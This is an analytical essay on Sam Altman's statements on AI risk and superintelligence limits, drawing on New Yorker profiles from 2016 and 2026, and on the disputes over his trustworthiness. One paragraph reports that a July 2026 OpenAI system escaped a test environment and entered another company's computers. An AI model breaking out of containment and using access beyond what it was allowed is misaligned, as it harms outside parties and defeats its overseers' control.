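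Altman sounded much less worried in "The Gentle Singularity", an essay he published in June 2025. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, and "We'll all get better stuff." Farrow and Marantz saw a change from existential terror to optimism. They also thought he had reduced alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want, to an inconvenience like the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram.

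They are right about the tone, but Altman had already used the comparison with social media in 2017, as a sign that people were already losing control. He was also still concerned about power, and wanted superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", a line quoted in The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*. Three months later Altman (2025), in *Abundant Intelligence*, suggested that access to AI might someday be a human right. Access would let people use AI, but it would not give them a vote on what the company builds next.

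Altman's tone changed again after July 2026, when an OpenAI system escaped from a test environment and got into another company's computers. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he called the incident OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He also said that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it.

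When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." His post, reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), also promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that a catastrophic risk of 10%, 1% or even 0.1% would be unacceptable, according to *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Taken literally, that standard is extremely strict, because it is hard to see how any test could show that the risk from a new kind of system is below one in a thousand.

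In a November interview, Altman said that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). On 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

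They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The score makes it easy to compare models on the same test, but it is less suited to a limit defined relative to people, because a model can be much better than people at predicting text without being equally far ahead in planning or persuasion.

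Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is hard to reconcile with the May 2015 email's claim that AI was coming whatever anyone did. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has put off training its next model from November to January. These short delays don't prove that the world could stop developing AI, but they show that laboratories can choose to go slower.

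The old objection about racing still applies. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, pointed out that the people warning of catastrophe are still trying to build the most powerful systems. A threshold that a lab had to prove it could safely pass would be a real constraint, so Downes (2026) was too dismissive in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the November statement, when he called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2016 Altman had at least suggested that society could decide through elected representatives.

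## Altman's character and Silicon Valley's mix of hope and fear

OpenAI never held the election that Altman described to Friend, so a great deal still depends on Altman's judgment. Much of the profile is about his character.

In a passage that SFist quoted, Altman said he had "narrow interests in technology" and "no patience for things I'm not interested in", such as parties and most people. Friend thought his greatest weakness was an "utter lack of interest in ineffective people", who he said unfortunately include most of us. The Common Reader repeated that line nine years later. Altman evidently knew how he came across, since he made fun of his reputation in a bathroom joke to Friend about hiding from "you humans" that he was the AI.

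Elizabeth Weil's 2023 New York magazine profile, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, reports that at Y Combinator, Altman texted and emailed founders every day and tracked how fast they answered, because he believed response time was one of the clearest differences between great founders and mediocre ones. He credited himself with "an absolutely delusional level of self-confidence" and thought he was very good at judging risk because he didn't get caught up in what other people think.

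That last trait is more useful for investing in startups than for running a laboratory with a dangerous technology. The best startups often look like bad ideas to almost everybody at first, but in such a laboratory, other people's alarm may be the first sign that something is wrong.

### What his friends said

Graham praised Altman in print long before Friend interviewed him. In 2008 he wrote that you could drop Altman on "an island full of cannibals", come back in five years, and "he'd be the king". A year later he wrote that a few people have "such force of will that they're going to get whatever they want". Hagy (2023) quotes both lines in the Fortune article *Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster and dramatic return could forecast even greater success*. Graham was describing Altman's temperament rather than his record, since Altman was then in his early twenties and running Loopt, which never caught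 on.

Graham and Livingston had plenty of time to form their opinion of Altman. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he recalled that Loopt's office was close to Y Combinator's and that he spent a lot of time there talking to both of them. But they hardly count as two independent sources, because they are married, founded Y Combinator together and chose him to run it.

Thiel went further than either. He told the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who wrote the 2025 Altman biography *The Optimist*, that "we should treat him as more of a messiah figure", according to the Kirkus review of the book. Thiel had invested in Altman's first fund, and if a pandemic came, Altman planned to fly with Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

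These friends admired Altman's will, persuasiveness and reach. None of their remarks is about whether he told the truth, and the one about his being king of an island of cannibals is not clearly praise. Lashinsky saw the same qualities in the profile in 2016 and called Altman a "master networker" and an "empire builder".

### Preparing for the worst

Friend portrayed an outlook that combines confidence that technology will remake the world with preparation for the world's collapse, and Altman was its clearest example. When he told the founders of a startup called Shypmate about his hobbies, he listed racing cars, flying rented planes, and "one odd one—I prep for survival".

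Altman blamed his friends for his disaster preparations, because they talk about the end of the world when they get drunk. He first described the release of a lethal synthetic virus. He said a Dutch lab had modified the H5N1 bird flu five years earlier to make it far more contagious, and the chance of someone releasing such a virus within twenty years had become "nonzero". He then named AI that attacks people, and nuclear war between nations over scarce resources. He had guns, gold, antibiotics, potassium iodide, batteries, water, and Israeli military gas masks, as well as a large piece of land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to.

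The list fits some of these dangers much better than others. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, so it would help after a nuclear war or accident. Water and batteries would help in almost any disaster, including an earthquake. But nothing on the list would help much against the kind of superhuman AI that Altman had described on his blog the year before, because the resources under Big Sur would be as useful to it as any others.

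Later accounts nevertheless made AI the reason for the supplies. Business Insider changed his "A.I. that attacks us" to an AI that becomes sentient before it attacks. Hagy merged two of the scenarios, so that AI uprisings cause the wars over resources. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back, The Deep Dive, a Canadian business site, published an article headlined "An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks In Case ...". The article quoted the whole passage, which lists the virus first. By then Altman was famous for AI, and a headline about bird flu would have attracted fewer readers.

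Altman's 2016 email to Business Insider was milder than any of this. He wrote that most of his friends didn't expect the world to end, but thought that technology makes the world more volatile and that there was "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for". A tail risk is a very unlikely but extreme outcome.

### Whether an optimist should stockpile

The Common Reader asks why Altman is stockpiling guns and gold if he really believes in unbounded progress. A calculation of expected value, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability, gives a simple answer. Supplies are worth buying if

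*p × V > C*,

where *p* is the chance that they save their owner's life, *V* is what the owner would pay to stay alive and *C* is what they cost. Suppose they cost $50,000 and the owner puts his life at $10 million, which is roughly the figure that American government agencies use when they weigh safety rules. The supplies are then a good purchase if there is more than a 0.5% chance that they save him. For someone who would pay $100 million, the threshold falls to one chance in 2,000. A person can think there is a 99% chance that technology makes everybody richer and still buy the gas masks, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. In Altman's case the cost was lower still, because he told Business Insider that Big Sur was his favorite place in the world anyway.

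So optimism and preparation don't conflict. But by the same reasoning, if a small chance of one man's death justifies spending $50,000, a small chance of everyone's death justifies spending vastly more, and that money should go toward prevention.

Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, made a moral version of this point in an article by Evan Osnos that The New Yorker published three months after the profile. Osnos found that many wealthy people in technology and finance were preparing for a breakdown. In KPBS's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, an interview about the article, he described an underground apartment complex in Kansas where homes cost about $3 million and all but the developer's own had sold. One chief executive told him the preparations were "logically rational" because groceries depend on supply chains, which depend on satellite positioning,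 which depends partly on the internet, and each of these can fail.

Levchin said his peers really feared "the pitchforks", a revolt by people the technology industry had left behind. A thread on the forum MetaFilter, *Doomsday Prep for the Super Rich* (2017), quotes the question he would ask them at parties: "How much money have you donated to your local homeless shelter?" He considered preparing for survival a moral miscalculation and thought people should invest in solutions instead of an escape.

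His objection is strong where the preparers could reduce the danger themselves, as with unrest over inequality, but weaker for an earthquake. It also doesn't fit Altman very well, because his three scenarios didn't include a revolt, and he was already paying for research into a basic income. His supplies did not detract from that work. A better objection is that a person with somewhere to flee to may take more risks with the place everyone else has to live. This applies to AI only if the escape would work, and Altman's supplies would not have protected him from the AI he was building.

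A pandemic did arrive less than four years after the profile. According to Weil, Altman wore his Israeli gas mask early in the pandemic, though he had told Business Insider he never expected to use his supplies. The New Zealand plan would probably have required him to arrive before March 2020, when the country closed its border to nearly everyone except its citizens and residents.

### The two billionaires and the simulation

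Friend's most repeated sentence, about two billionaires and their secret scientists, has a similar history, except that nobody could check the original.

The usual argument for the simulation hypothesis comes from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An advanced civilization might have enough computing power to run detailed simulations of its ancestors, with conscious people inside them. If it ran many, simulated people would greatly outnumber the original ones. If there are *N* simulated people for every original person, and nobody can tell from the inside which kind they are, the chance of being an original is 1 in *N* + 1. Musk had said in June 2016 that the chance was one in billions, which assumes an enormous *N*. Bostrom was more careful and left open the possibility that civilizations die out before they can run such simulations, or choose not to run them.

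After Business Insider and the Independent had reported Friend's sentence as news, other outlets added to it. Big Think's *Two billionaires are financing an escape from the real matrix* guessed that the two were Altman, because of the bathroom joke, and Musk, because of his public remarks. Griffin had been more careful in the Independent, noting that Friend didn't indicate whether Altman was one of them. Then Brown, in *'The Matrix' revisited*, a Digital Trends article that drew on Vanity Fair, presented Friend's sentence as something Altman had "told The New Yorker". The error matters because Brown's readers would think that a well-connected investor had vouched for the project, when only Friend had.

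The Guardian kept the attribution to The New Yorker in an article that the Oxford Martin School reposted, and asked scientists about the simulation hypothesis. Rich Terrile of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory thought it extraordinarily unlikely that we are not in a simulation. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, objected that the argument relies on the laws of physics in the world running the simulation, which people inside it would know nothing about. The Harvard physicist Lisa Randall said, "There's no real evidence."

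None of these articles adds a name, a sum of money or a second source, so the claim still rests on Friend's one sentence. It may well be true in some modest form. Tegmark suggested that physicists could look for places where a simulation takes shortcuts to save computing power, and a billionaire who paid someone to do this might describe it in grander terms. An actual escape is harder to make sense of, because people in Bostrom's version are part of the program and, unlike those in *The Matrix*, have no bodies outside it to wake up in.

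### The 2026 profile

The New Yorker returned to Altman in April 2026 to examine whether anyone should trust him. Farrow and Marantz spoke with more than 100 people and interviewed Altman many times. They also obtained internal documents, including some of the material Sutskever had collected before the board fired Altman in 2023. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they found a long series of smaller episodes rather than a single piece of damning evidence.

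Zvi quotes many of them. Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. In 2017 he warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in government money to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things," and never sent any. Two years later Amodei confronted him about the clause that let Microsoft block a merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied the clause existed, even after Amodei read it aloud.

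In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Four people who worked on or with the team said the team got between 1% and 2%. OpenAI disputes this.

Altman most often replied that he didn't remember, which neither confirms nor refutes the accounts. He said he didn't recall describing China's efforts in quite that way, or the scene with Amodei, or saying "I can't change my personality" when the board, after firing him, pressed him to admit a pattern of deception.

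Some of the witnesses have reasons to be hostile. Amodei runs a competitor, and Farrow said that rivals had also pushed damaging claims about Altman for which he found no evidence. But rivalry can't explain all the complaints, because several come from notes and messages that people wrote at the time, before they were competitors. Zvi thought the article was mostly fair, although he put it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism. One example is the ping-pong story, in which colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to have been a champion player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman says this was probably a joke, and even a serious claim would hardly matter on its own.

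Days after the article appeared, and hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman published a long reply on his blog. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that he called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". He said he wasn't proud of being conflict-averse, which had caused great pain for him and OpenAI. He apologized to people he had hurt and said OpenAI now had to "operate in a more predictable way".

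Aversion to conflict would explain much of Altman's behavior, since someone who hates to disappoint people may well promise the same job to two of them. It doesn't explain the meetings about China, where he stood to gain a lot of money and had no conflict to avoid.

### The departure from Y Combinator

Farrow and Marantz disagree most directly with a source from the 2016 profile about how Altman left Y Combinator. They reported that by 2018 several partners were so frustrated with Altman that they complained to Graham. Graham and Livingston then had a frank conversation with Altman, and afterward, they wrote, Graham told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. By their account, Graham was "unambiguous" in private that the reason was the partners' mistrust, and he once told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time".

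Graham rejects this. *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), a post on Gruber's blog Daring Fireball, includes his objections in full. Graham says that when OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work there full-time, Y Combinator should find someone else to run it, and Altman agreed. Graham says he and Livingston would have been just as content if Altman had found someone else to run OpenAI. He wrote in April 2026 that he keeps insisting on this because "it's so annoying to read false accounts of my own actions".

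Graham also explained the remark about lying. After Altman resigned, a partner told Graham that he and some others had been unhappy. Graham replied that Altman had described the partners as happy, so Altman must have been "either out of touch or lying to us". Graham added that every president of the firm says the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor had been wrong about it too.

Both accounts have the founders pressing Altman to give up one of his jobs, but they differ on what Graham knew beforehand, so Zvi was too quick to conclude that Graham's denial didn't contradict Farrow and Marantz's account. Mistrust could have been the reason for the pressure if partners complained to Graham in 2018, but not if he learned of their unhappiness only after the resignation. Graham was there, which counts in his favor, but he is also defending his own choice of successor. Farrow and Marantz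 relied on several founders and partners and on documents from the time.

The public record fits a messy exit better than a simple choice between two jobs. In May 2019 Y Combinator announced that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman". Within months it edited the post to read that he had stepped away from any formal position, and later removed that phrase too. A regulatory filing still listed him as chairman in 2021, though Altman says he didn't know this until much later. None of this shows that anyone removed him for lying. Gruber pointed out that Graham never wrote in his posts that week that Altman is honest.

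### The same traits, praised and blamed

The qualities that people held against Altman in 2026 are largely the ones his friends had admired. Graham had spoken of his "force of will"; Farrow and Marantz write that most of their sources saw a "relentless will to power". One technology executive described the man who would end up king of the island as capable of "Jedi mind tricks". The executive said that watching Altman outmaneuver people after his firing was like watching an AI break out of the box its makers had built.

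Other writers had already begun to read his ambition this way. Almost everyone in technology whom Weil interviewed in 2023 asked her not to name them because they feared his power. Karen Hao recounts in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI, that Altman onstage called *The Mind of Napoleon* the best book he had read the previous year. The Common Reader quotes the passage and expresses alarm that he admired Napoleon's skill at building a system in which "you can kind of control the people". But Altman also called Napoleon deeply flawed, and many people who read about emperors are harmless.

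Part of the change comes from Altman's move from Y Combinator to OpenAI. A founder who turns down Y Combinator's money loses little by misjudging its president, and founders can compare what he tells each of them. OpenAI's safety researchers and directors had to rely on what Altman told them about products and contracts, and the public had to rely on those researchers and directors.

But some people had doubts about Altman well before OpenAI existed. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist*, Hagey reports that Altman nearly lost his job at Loopt over allegations that in 2009 he had helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code. Aaron Swartz, a programmer who was in Y Combinator's first batch with Altman, told a friend shortly before he died in 2013 that Altman "can never be trusted". Farrow and Marantz heard this secondhand, and Swartz can't explain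 what he meant. Still, neither Swartz nor anyone at Loopt was competing with OpenAI.

The 2016 and 2026 profiles seem to contradict each other on whether Altman cares what people think. In Friend's profile, he has no patience for most people and doesn't care about their opinions. In the 2026 profile, a former board member describes a strong desire "to be liked in any given interaction" and an almost complete lack of concern for the consequences of deceiving someone. Farrow, who came to think Altman was less Machiavellian than his harshest critics believe, also described him as a people-pleaser who often "wants what you want in this moment". Both accounts could be accurate if Altman wants agreement from whoever is in the room and thinks little about how they will judge him later. The indifference may also have been partly how he liked to see himself, since Friend heard about it largely from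 Altman, while the board member had watched him deal with colleagues who disagreed with one another.
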